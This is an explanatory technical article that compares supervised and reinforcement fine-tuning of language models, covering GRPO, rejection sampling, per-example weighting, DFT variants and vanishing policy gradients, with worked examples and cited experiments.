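# Reinforcement fine-tuning and supervised fine-tuning of language models: which learns faster and which generalises better

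## What supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement fine-tuning (RL) are two ways of training a language model further after pretraining, which fits a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, solve problems or keep to a format, so developers train it again on something narrower. In SFT, they supply example answers and raise the probability that the model produces them. In RL, they sample answers from the model, score them, and raise the probability of those that score well. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion.

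### The two objectives

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens written before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which makes the language model a policy. A rollout is a complete answer sampled from the model during training.

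SFT needs a dataset $D$ of prompts paired with answers, and minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The logarithm is zero when the model gives a token probability 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Because of the minus sign, the loss is larger when the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens of the example answer. The model does not choose $y$. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to behaviour cloning, an older technique that trains a policy to copy recorded expert actions.

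RL needs only prompts and a reward function $r$, and maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one from which training started. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many recent runs on reasoning tasks drop this term. The reward can come from human ratings or from another network trained to imitate them. In mathematics and programming it is more often a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample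 Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

The two formulas differ in where $y$ comes from. Data is on-policy if the answers are sampled from the current model, and off-policy if they come from any other source, such as a textbook, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues point out that this differs from the distinction between offline and online training, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed in advance.

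A checking program returns 0 or 1 and has no slope to follow, so the gradient of the RL objective takes a small detour. Leaving the KL term aside, and using the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which an SFT step on the answer $y$ would push the weights. RL therefore takes SFT-like steps on the model's own answers, with each step multiplied by the answer's reward.

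In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the raw reward to make the gradient estimate less noisy. The baseline is typically an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an answer did than the model's usual answer. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. However, an individual wrong answer now has a negative weight instead of zero.

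Algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the baseline. PPO, the standard method in the first years of RL on language models, trains a second network for the purpose. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

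### One update on one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the dataset contains this worked solution: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408. The probabilities below are invented, and each number counts as one token.

In SFT, the training program feeds the prompt and the solution through the network together. At each position in the solution, it looks up the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. Say the model gave 0.9 to 340, 0.8 to 68 and 0.5 to 408. Each token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so these tokens add 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69 to the loss, and the update raises all three probabilities. Raising the probability of 408 lowers the total probability of the alternatives, such as 398 and 418, even though the data contains no wrong answers. The update also makes the model more likely to use the solution's method. If the base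 model usually computes 17 × 25 − 17, SFT moves it away from a method that also works.

GRPO uses only the number 408, not the worked solution. The training program samples a group of answers from the model, say eight. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses groups of eight on a synthetic arithmetic task, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Two of the eight answers end in 408 and receive reward 1, and the other six receive 0. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets the advantage (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The upward pushes on the two correct answers total 3.46, as do the downward pushes on the six wrong ones. These figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.

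Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a rollout finds 340 and 68 correctly but adds them up to 398, training lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the mistake, while a successful rollout with the same steps raises their probability. Training separates the useful steps from the harmful ones only over many groups. However, the model can use any method that reaches the right answer. If one of the two correct rollouts computed 17 × 25 − 17, its probability rises as well. The probability of a rollout that reached 408 through a lucky slip also rises, which is why OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, advises making tasks hard to guess.

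The full GRPO objective also includes PPO's clip, which removes the gradient for a token once its probability has moved more than a set margin in the desired direction since the answers were sampled. The clip has no effect on the first step after sampling, because no probabilities have changed yet.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, and so are the mean, the standard deviation and every numerator in the formula. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are zero. The program has generated and checked eight answers, but the reward on this prompt contributes nothing to the update, which *RePO* (2025) lists among the limitations of GRPO. Only the KL term can still act, by pulling the model back towards the reference. The same happens when all eight answers are correct, though there was then little left to learn.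 An SFT step on the same prompt would have updated the model in either case.

### Between the two, and the trouble with "RFT"

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning combines elements of both methods. It samples several answers per prompt from the model, keeps those that a checker marks correct, and runs ordinary SFT on them. From the group above, it would keep two answers and discard six. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) emphasises the variety of the solutions kept. In one of its examples, they all reach 10 but arrange the equations differently. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) focuses more on the discarded answers, because on many problems a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and the failures also carry information about its reasoning.

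In the usual version the answers come from a frozen copy of the model. They are on-policy for the first update and drift off-policy from then on. An online version draws fresh answers from the current model as training proceeds. *DeepSeekMath* writes all these methods as one gradient in which only the source of the answers and the weight on each answer vary. For the prompt with two correct answers out of eight, leaving out GRPO's KL term, the weights are:

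| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | dataset | 1 | 1 (no check) |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | frozen copy of the model | 1 | 0 |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | current model | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO | current model | +1.73 | −0.58 |

*DeepSeekMath* also compared three of these methods on two mathematics benchmarks, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Online rejection sampling matched the frozen version early in training and clearly beat it later, once the model had moved away from its starting point, and GRPO did better than both. Comparing the two versions of rejection sampling isolates the effect of fresher data fairly well. The GRPO result is harder to interpret because GRPO used a trained reward model while rejection sampling used a correctness check, so the methods differed in more than how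 they treated wrong answers.

The abbreviation "RFT" is still used in two ways. Much of the literature, including *DeepSeekMath*, uses it for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while OpenAI uses it for reinforcement fine-tuning with a grader, on a platform that it is now winding down. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on reordering lists of items, "RFT" means sampling eight responses per prompt from a frozen model and keeping at most one. This left 1,940 training examples from 6,000 prompts, and at the smaller of two model sizes no resulting checkpoint beat the SFT model it started from on the development set. That result concerns SFT on filtered data, but a reader who took "RFT" to mean reinforcement fine-tuning would count it as a failure of RL.

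### What "faster" and "generalises" can mean

The number of updates is the most obvious measure of learning speed but the least informative, because the experimenter chooses how large each step is. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, a fiftyfold difference; the difference was twentyfold in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments. An SFT update may therefore move the model further simply because its learning rate is higher.

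Reinforcement fine-tuning can learn quickly when speed is measured per labelled example rather than by training time. OpenAI tells customers that a few dozen good examples can be enough, but that these jobs tend to take longer than SFT jobs. This is possible because RL reuses the same prompts many times. Lambert puts standard SFT at one or two passes over the data and RL with verifiable rewards at hundreds or thousands. The labels also differ, since an SFT label is a whole worked solution and an RL label can be a single number.

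One can also count rollouts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, sampled eight answers per prompt in their RL run. They could match the SFT data to about 10,000 prompts that the model solved at least once, about 39,000 correct rollouts, or about 138,000 rollouts in all. A comparison that matches the number of solved prompts can therefore be very unequal in total rollouts.

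Finally, learning speed can be measured in compute. In RL, the model has to generate its answers token by token before it can learn from them, whereas in SFT it processes a finished solution in one pass. Producing that solution can also take compute. Hou and colleagues drew up to 128 answers per question from a larger model to obtain one correct example for SFT. Whether this compute is counted can determine which method appears to use less.

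"Generalises" also has several meanings. In its weakest sense, it means solving new problems of the same kind, such as 18 × 23 after training on 17 × 24. This includes longer problems under the same rules, provided the difference in length is stated. A stricter test changes the rules. In base nine, 17 × 24 is 431, and a model that has learned only decimal multiplication will get it wrong. Another stricter test is transfer to other subjects. Hou and colleagues train on mathematics and test on twelve sets of tasks that include science and action planning. Finally, "generalises" can mean keeping old skills, so that a model that has improved at arithmetic can still do what the base model could, such as write code.

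The label "out-of-domain" does not make clear which sense applies. *DeepSeekMath* ran RL on English word problems and competition problems and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including a Chinese school mathematics test on which accuracy rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent. That test is still mathematics, and the preceding SFT stage had included Chinese school problems. The term also covers the tests of Hou and colleagues, which are outside mathematics altogether.

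The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) popularised the claim that SFT memorises its training data while RL learns something that carries over. The paper's experiments changed the rules or the visual surroundings of a task between training and test. The sections below test this claim and specify the unit of speed or the kind of generalisation for each comparison.

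## How each method divides its effort between easy and hard examples

At equal step size, SFT needs fewer updates than RL to raise the probability of an answer that the base model rarely gives. Sampling explains part of the gap, because the model earns a reward only when it samples the right answer, which it rarely does. But a gap remains even when the RL gradient is exact, because the two objectives give different weights to the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

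### Three weights

Take a prompt with a single correct answer, which the model gives with probability $p$. The log-odds of that answer are

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer, its log-odds are $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$. This is 0 at $p = 0.5$, about −2.2 at $p = 0.1$ and −6.9 at $p = 0.001$. It equals the network's raw score for the correct answer minus the log-sum-exp of the scores for all the other answers, so it is a natural scale for tracking training. Solving for $p$ gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which has slope $dp/dz = p(1-p)$.

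SFT maximises $\log p$, while the plain policy gradient maximises $p$ itself, which is the average reward on this prompt. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = 1-p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

GRPO divides the policy gradient by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a very large group, the measured standard deviation is close to this value, so the weight becomes $p(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Equivalently, GRPO in this limit maximises the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$ (Davis and Recht, 2025, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*).

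All three methods therefore push $z$ upwards and differ only in how strongly they do so. Compare a prompt that the model solves 90 per cent of the time with one that it solves 1 per cent of the time. The plain policy gradient gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.0099, so the easy prompt gets about nine times as much weight. SFT gives them 0.10 and 0.99, so the hard prompt gets about ten times as much. GRPO gives them 0.30 and 0.10, which again favours the easy prompt, but only by a factor of about three. Both RL weights are largest for prompts that the model solves half the time and fall off symmetrically on either side, so a prompt solved 99 per cent of the time gets the same weight as one solved 1 per cent of the time.

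If $z$ rises at a rate equal to the weight, integrating from the initial accuracy $p_0$ to even odds gives the training time. With $u = (1-p_0)/p_0$, the odds against the correct answer at the start,

$$t_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \ln u + 1 - \tfrac{1}{u}, \qquad t_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = 2\Big(\sqrt{u} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{u}}\Big), \qquad t_{\mathrm{PG}} = 2\ln u + u - \tfrac{1}{u}$$

| Initial accuracy $p_0$ | SFT | GRPO (large groups) | Plain policy gradient |
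|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 63 | 1,013 |

The time unit is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. Each tenfold drop in initial accuracy adds about 2.3 units to the SFT time. At low accuracies, the same drop multiplies the GRPO time by about 3.2 and the policy-gradient time by about 10.

The calculation assumes SFT already has the correct answer and ignores the work needed to obtain it. It treats prompts as independent, although in a real network progress on one prompt changes others. It also assumes exact gradients, which makes GRPO look better than it is in practice. With groups of eight at $p = 0.01$, 92 per cent of groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to the update, and the average weight is about 0.026 instead of 0.10. The calculation also omits the Adam optimiser, which most fine-tuning runs use and which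 rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. Adam can undo a slowdown shared by every prompt, but it doesn't remove the uneven division of effort between easy and hard prompts.

### Image classification with exact gradients

*Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) tested the first two weights in real networks. An image classifier is a policy whose answer is a single label, and it earns a reward of 1 if the label is right. Because the dataset supplies the correct label, a program can compute the policy gradient exactly, which removes exploration and sampling noise from the comparison. Osband compared the policy gradient with cross-entropy, which is the SFT loss for a one-token answer, and scored both by expected accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the correct label. The policy gradient maximises this same quantity.

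On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a standard network (ResNet-50) reached 62 per cent expected accuracy with cross-entropy and 4.2 per cent with the exact policy gradient at the same learning rate. The policy gradient stayed below 5 per cent at every rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$, so a poor choice of rate does not explain the result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the difference was small (96.3 against 96.8 per cent), and the policy gradient caught up when Osband extended training from 10,000 steps to 100,000.

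The table above suggests why the two datasets differ so much. An untrained classifier gives each of ten digits a probability of about 0.1, and from there the policy gradient takes about four times as long as cross-entropy. With a thousand classes, the starting probability is about 0.001, and the policy gradient takes almost 130 times as long. The networks also differed, so this explains the gap only roughly.

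Favouring easy examples is not always a mistake, however. According to Osband, the best division depends on how much training remains, which neither weight takes into account. In a simplified model, the learner has a fixed budget of log-odds to share among independent examples. Suppose one example starts at $z = 3$ ($p = 0.95$) and another at $z = -6$ ($p = 0.0025$), and the budget is 6. Giving the whole budget to the hard example brings it to even odds and raises total expected accuracy by 0.50. The policy gradient splits the budget equally, moving the examples to $z = 6$ and $z = -3$, for a gain of 0.09. Osband calls this the polishing trap, because half the budget goes into an answer that was already nearly certain.

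Cross-entropy fails in the opposite case, the lost-cause trap. Suppose one example is at even odds, 99 others are at $z = -10$, and the budget is 2. None of the 99 can come close to even odds, so the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the first, for a gain of 0.38. Cross-entropy gives each of the 99 at least as much weight as the first, so the first gets at most 1 per cent of the budget and the total gain is below 0.006.

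Osband's remedy, the horizon loss, uses the weight

$$w(z,h) = \sigma(z+h)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the budget that remains. The second factor is the room left for improvement. The first is the probability the example would reach if the whole remaining budget went to it. A very large $h$ gives the SFT weight $1-p$, and $h = 0$ gives the policy-gradient weight $p(1-p)$. During training, Osband sets $h$ in proportion to the sum of the learning rates still to come, so the loss starts close to cross-entropy and ends as the policy gradient.

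At a constant learning rate, this raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose most probable label is right) from 67.4 to 69.6 per cent. The gain fell to about 0.6 percentage points when the learning rate decayed over the run, as it does in most serious training. Even that may be a slight overestimate, because Osband chose the constant of proportionality using test accuracy. The exact formula seems to matter less than the order. Using cross-entropy for the first 90 per cent of steps and the policy gradient for the rest did about as well on MNIST, and slightly better on ResNet-50 with a decaying rate.

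Wrong labels hurt cross-entropy more than the policy gradient. Once a network has learned what a cat looks like, a cat labelled "lorry" has very low $p$, and cross-entropy gives it nearly the maximum weight. Osband replaced a random share of MNIST's training labels with wrong ones and kept the test labels clean. The policy gradient had a higher top-1 error than cross-entropy without noise, but a lower one on average from 20 per cent noise upwards. Osband did not run the policy gradient on noisy labels with ResNet-50, but the horizon loss's lead over cross-entropy on that network grew from 3.3 points at 10 per cent noise to 7.3 at 50 per cent.

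In language models, the expected policy gradient on a prompt still contains the factor $p(1-p)$, the slope of the pass rate $p$ with respect to its log-odds $z$, however many answers count as correct. The size of the deficit does not transfer, because Osband's classifiers were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained model already solves many of its training prompts fairly often. GRPO's normalisation also softens the weighting. RL on a language model has to estimate $p$ from samples, which brings back the difficulties that Osband removed. SFT differs too, because a demonstration is usually one of many correct answers, so raising its probability is not quite the same as raising the pass rate. The next section covers a theorem that Razin and colleagues prove about the slowdown in language models.

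### SFT as a policy gradient with a hidden reward

One can also express the difference between the weights as a difference in reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own answers. For a demonstration $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

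The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled answer matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Written this way, the SFT gradient looks like an RL policy gradient with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for an exact match and 0 for any other answer. If the demonstration had probability 0.01, the reward for matching it would be 100.

Wu and colleagues' algebra is correct, but it does not support their conclusion that unlikely demonstrations produce excessively large gradients, to which they trace SFT's weak generalisation. The model would sample the demonstration only once in a hundred tries, and the reward of 100 cancels this out. Training that waited for the model to sample it would be extremely noisy, but SFT reads the answer from the dataset. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), which builds on the same rewriting, points out that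 the ordinary cross-entropy gradient on the network's raw scores stays bounded. The weight $1-p$ shows this, since it never exceeds 1. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out another limit of the rewriting. When it applies to single tokens, the text before each token still comes from the demonstration, so the data remains off-policy.

The fix that Wu and colleagues propose, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), changes one line of code. It multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token:

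$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}\big(p_t\big)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here sg holds the factor constant when the gradient is taken. The push on a token's log-odds is then $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is the policy-gradient weight for a single token.

This is still quite different from RL. The exact policy gradient for reproducing a whole demonstration would multiply each token's gradient by the probability of the complete answer. If each token has probability 0.955, a 100-token answer has probability 0.01, and a 1,000-token answer about $10^{-20}$. When Wu and colleagues tried weighting by the whole answer's probability, the model hardly changed, scoring 15.92 per cent before training and 15.75 per cent after.

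Token-level weighting did far better. On 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, SFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five benchmarks from 15.9 to 18.0 per cent, and DFT raised it to 31.6. DFT also learned faster, passing SFT's best final accuracy within the first 10 to 20 steps. When Wu and colleagues trained on correct answers sampled from the base model itself, DFT reached 35.4 per cent, compared with 24.0 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 32.0 for GRPO. The last comparison is weak evidence against RL in general, since it covers one small model and a GRPO run with groups of only four answers.

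### Why ignoring unlikely tokens helps, and when it hurts

If exploding gradients do not explain DFT's success, the best evidence for what does comes from *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The paper holds the demonstrations fixed and varies only the loss, in a family whose weight on a token's log-odds is $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$. Ordinary SFT is $\alpha = 0$, and $\alpha = 1$ is essentially DFT. The paper also tests ordinary SFT without the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT averaged 17.0 per cent, the DFT-like loss 32.8, and SFT without the unlikely tokens 32.0. Almost all of the gain therefore came from ignoring tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

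Giving less weight to unlikely tokens makes sense in mathematics. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the tokens of the training solutions an average probability of 0.81, and many of the less likely tokens are matters of wording. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT leaves least likely are mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Like Osband's wrong labels, these tokens take up training effort without making answers more accurate when the model can already do much of the mathematics.

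The ranking reverses when the model initially gives the correct tokens low probability. Li and colleagues trained models on puzzles made of large letters drawn with text characters, where the average token probability was about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 per cent after ordinary SFT and none after training with the DFT-like loss. Three other models also solved none with that loss, though SFT brought them only to about 1 per cent. On medical reasoning, where the average probability was near 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. Wu and colleagues report a similar failure on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. These results fit the table of times, in which the weight $p(1-p)$ slows learning slightly at high initial probabilities and greatly at low ones.

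DFT also has a feedback problem. Its weights come from the model in training, so a token that becomes more likely gets more weight, and one that becomes less likely gets less. *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT moved models further from their pretrained predictions than SFT did, pushing favoured tokens towards certainty, and proposes taking the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep DFT's changing weights and add a KL penalty for leaving the base model. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, with these average scores on three tests:

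| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.4 |
| SFT | 33.4 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 |
| DFT | 29.2 |
| DFT with KL penalty | 42.0 |

The penalty did not help SFT, so the gain comes from combining it with DFT. More data also helped. With 100,000 questions, DFT without the penalty scored 38.1 per cent, overtaking SFT at 35.7 per cent. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses controlled synthetic tasks, likewise finds that the outcome depends on the data. DFT could outperform SFT when there were too few examples for their difficulty, but it was limited in how well it could fit highly complex data.

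Later variants differ in whether they give less weight to hard or easy examples. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, go further than DFT and reduce the weight of whole demonstrations to which the model assigns a lower likelihood than the batch average. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps a factor of one minus the pass rate, which reduces the update on prompts the model already solves.

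A low probability can mean either that the demonstration is noisy or that the model has something to learn, and the probability alone doesn't show which. *InfoSFT* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical oracle that also knows how likely each token is under the expert who wrote the data. Training should give more weight to a token that is likely under the expert but unlikely under the model. If the model already assigns a token a higher probability than the expert does, training should not raise that probability any further. Real datasets rarely include the expert's probabilities, so practical methods have to guess them.

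### Objectives between likelihood and expected reward

RL can adopt SFT's weighting while still training on the model's own samples, because the choice of weight does not depend on where the answers come from. *From Language to Programs* (2017), which studies models that translate sentences into small programs, explains that RL maximises the sum of the success probabilities over all examples, while maximum likelihood maximises their product. An example with a success probability near zero therefore has little effect on RL's sum but brings the maximum-likelihood product close to zero.

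Changing the divisor can switch a method from one weighting to the other. Say we sample $N$ answers to a prompt, of which $K$ are correct, and add up the SFT gradients of the correct ones. Dividing the sum by $N$ estimates the plain policy gradient. Dividing it by $K$, and skipping the prompt if $K = 0$, comes close to the gradient of $\log p$, as Davis and Recht show. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore has the first weighting if each kept answer counts equally, and the second if each solved prompt does.

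*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what dividing by $K$ optimises when $N$ is finite. It starts from the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples all fail, or one minus pass@k for that prompt. Keeping only the first term gives the plain policy gradient, while keeping all of them gives maximum likelihood. Dividing by $K$ keeps exactly the first $N$. The weight on the log-odds is then

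$$(1-p)\,\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

which is SFT's weight multiplied by the chance that at least one of the $N$ samples is correct. At $p = 0.01$, this is 0.15 for 16 samples and 0.72 for 128, compared with 0.99 for SFT and 0.0099 for the plain policy gradient. More sampling thus moves the objective itself towards likelihood, whereas for the plain policy gradient it only reduces noise.

On ImageNet, where the paper could compare MaxRL with exact cross-entropy, MaxRL tracked it closely when given enough sampled labels, as the formula predicts. The plain policy gradient made little progress from the low starting accuracy, in agreement with Osband's result. On language models, MaxRL's advantage depended on the length of training. A model with 360 million parameters, trained repeatedly on the school word problems of GSM8K, reached its peak accuracy after about 10 passes with GRPO or the plain policy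 gradient. MaxRL was slower at first, but overtook both at around 30 passes and ended higher. This fits Osband's budget argument, which implies that favouring easy prompts works better early in training and favouring hard prompts works better later.

Davis and Recht doubt that any weighting is best in general, because a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would put all its probability on correct answers under every one of them. The choice would affect only how the model gets there. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) reaches a similar view with an adjustable weight. It multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ is the plain policy gradient and $\gamma = 1$ is maximum likelihood, and compares the options at equal update length. Extra weight on hard prompts then leaves less for easier ones, which lowers the total gain if the hard prompts improve little. The extra weight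 also makes updates noisier. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, the plain policy gradient scales that rollout's direction by 1/16, whereas MaxRL uses it at full strength.

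## What a low starting accuracy costs reinforcement fine-tuning

A low pass rate slows RL in two ways. The expected gradient is small, as the previous section showed for exact gradients. The model also samples few correct answers, so most estimates of that gradient are zero.

### A flat gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the size of the policy gradient for a single prompt. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1. Let $T$ be the length of the answer in tokens, and $J(x)$ the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can change the network's raw token scores. Then

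$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,T\,J(x)\cdot \mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

where STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to $x$. If nearly all the likely answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

The proof splits the answers by whether their reward lies within a threshold $c$ of the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers outside this range have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$, so they add at most $4TJ\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The remaining answers have almost equal rewards. Equal rewards would give no gradient, because raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others by the same total. The remaining answers therefore add at most $2TJc$. Setting $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ gives the bound.

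The bound is loose for right-or-wrong rewards. As $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the bound shrinks about sixfold, while the exact factor $p(1-p)$ from the previous section shrinks 250-fold. But the theorem also covers graded rewards, such as translation quality scores, which have no pass rate. Razin and colleagues extend it to PPO, whose gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each round of updates.

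Neither Adam nor a higher learning rate solves the problem, because both rescale the gradient after it has been summed over all the prompts in a batch. A prompt at $p = 0.5$ therefore still contributes 250 times as much to the gradient as one at $p = 0.001$.

GRPO rescales each prompt separately, but this only partly helps. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL term, the GRPO gradient on a prompt is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In very large groups, the ratio of this bound between the same two prompts would be about 16 to 1.

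Razin and colleagues also proved how much time a flat gradient costs in a simplified setting. A linear classifier chooses among several labels, the correct label earns 1 and the others −1, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. The inputs are perpendicular to one another, so learning one does not affect the rest. Take an input that the pretrained classifier gets wrong, and suppose it gives all the wrong labels the same probability. They then stay equal throughout training, which leaves a single equation for the gap between the correct label's score and the others. From its solution, the time until the correct label becomes the most probable is

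$$t_{\mathrm{RL}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{STD}^2}\right), \qquad t_{\mathrm{SFT}} = O\!\left(\ln\frac{1}{\mathrm{STD}}\right)$$

with STD measured before fine-tuning. The symbol $\Omega$ marks a lower bound and $O$ an upper bound, both up to constants. With these rewards $\mathrm{STD}^2 = 4p(1-p)$, so at low accuracy the two bounds depend on $p$ in the same way as the policy-gradient and SFT times in the previous section's table.

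To test this in real networks, Razin and colleagues pretrained models to give answers that fine-tuning would have to change. They gave each training example several random labels and trained on all of them, so the model spread its probability roughly evenly over those labels. For fine-tuning, each example had one correct label. For some examples, that label was not one of the pretraining labels, so nearly every answer the model was likely to give earned the same low reward. With so few labels, they could again compute the exact gradient.

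The tests used a small network on MNIST, a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 photographs, and a small BERT model that rated the similarity of sentences. RL had no difficulty with examples whose correct label the model had already learned, but it could not reach a high reward in reasonable time on those with a new label. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both. All these runs used Adam. RL also failed when the starting reward was uniform but fairly high, which confirms that the problem is the lack of variation in reward rather than its low level. Osband's classifiers, described in the previous section, started from random weights, so these experiments extend the finding to models that have already learned something else.

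The same paper used PPO to fine-tune GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many inputs with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward across outputs. One was NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. The base model often continued the passage instead of answering, so all its likely outputs scored about equally badly.

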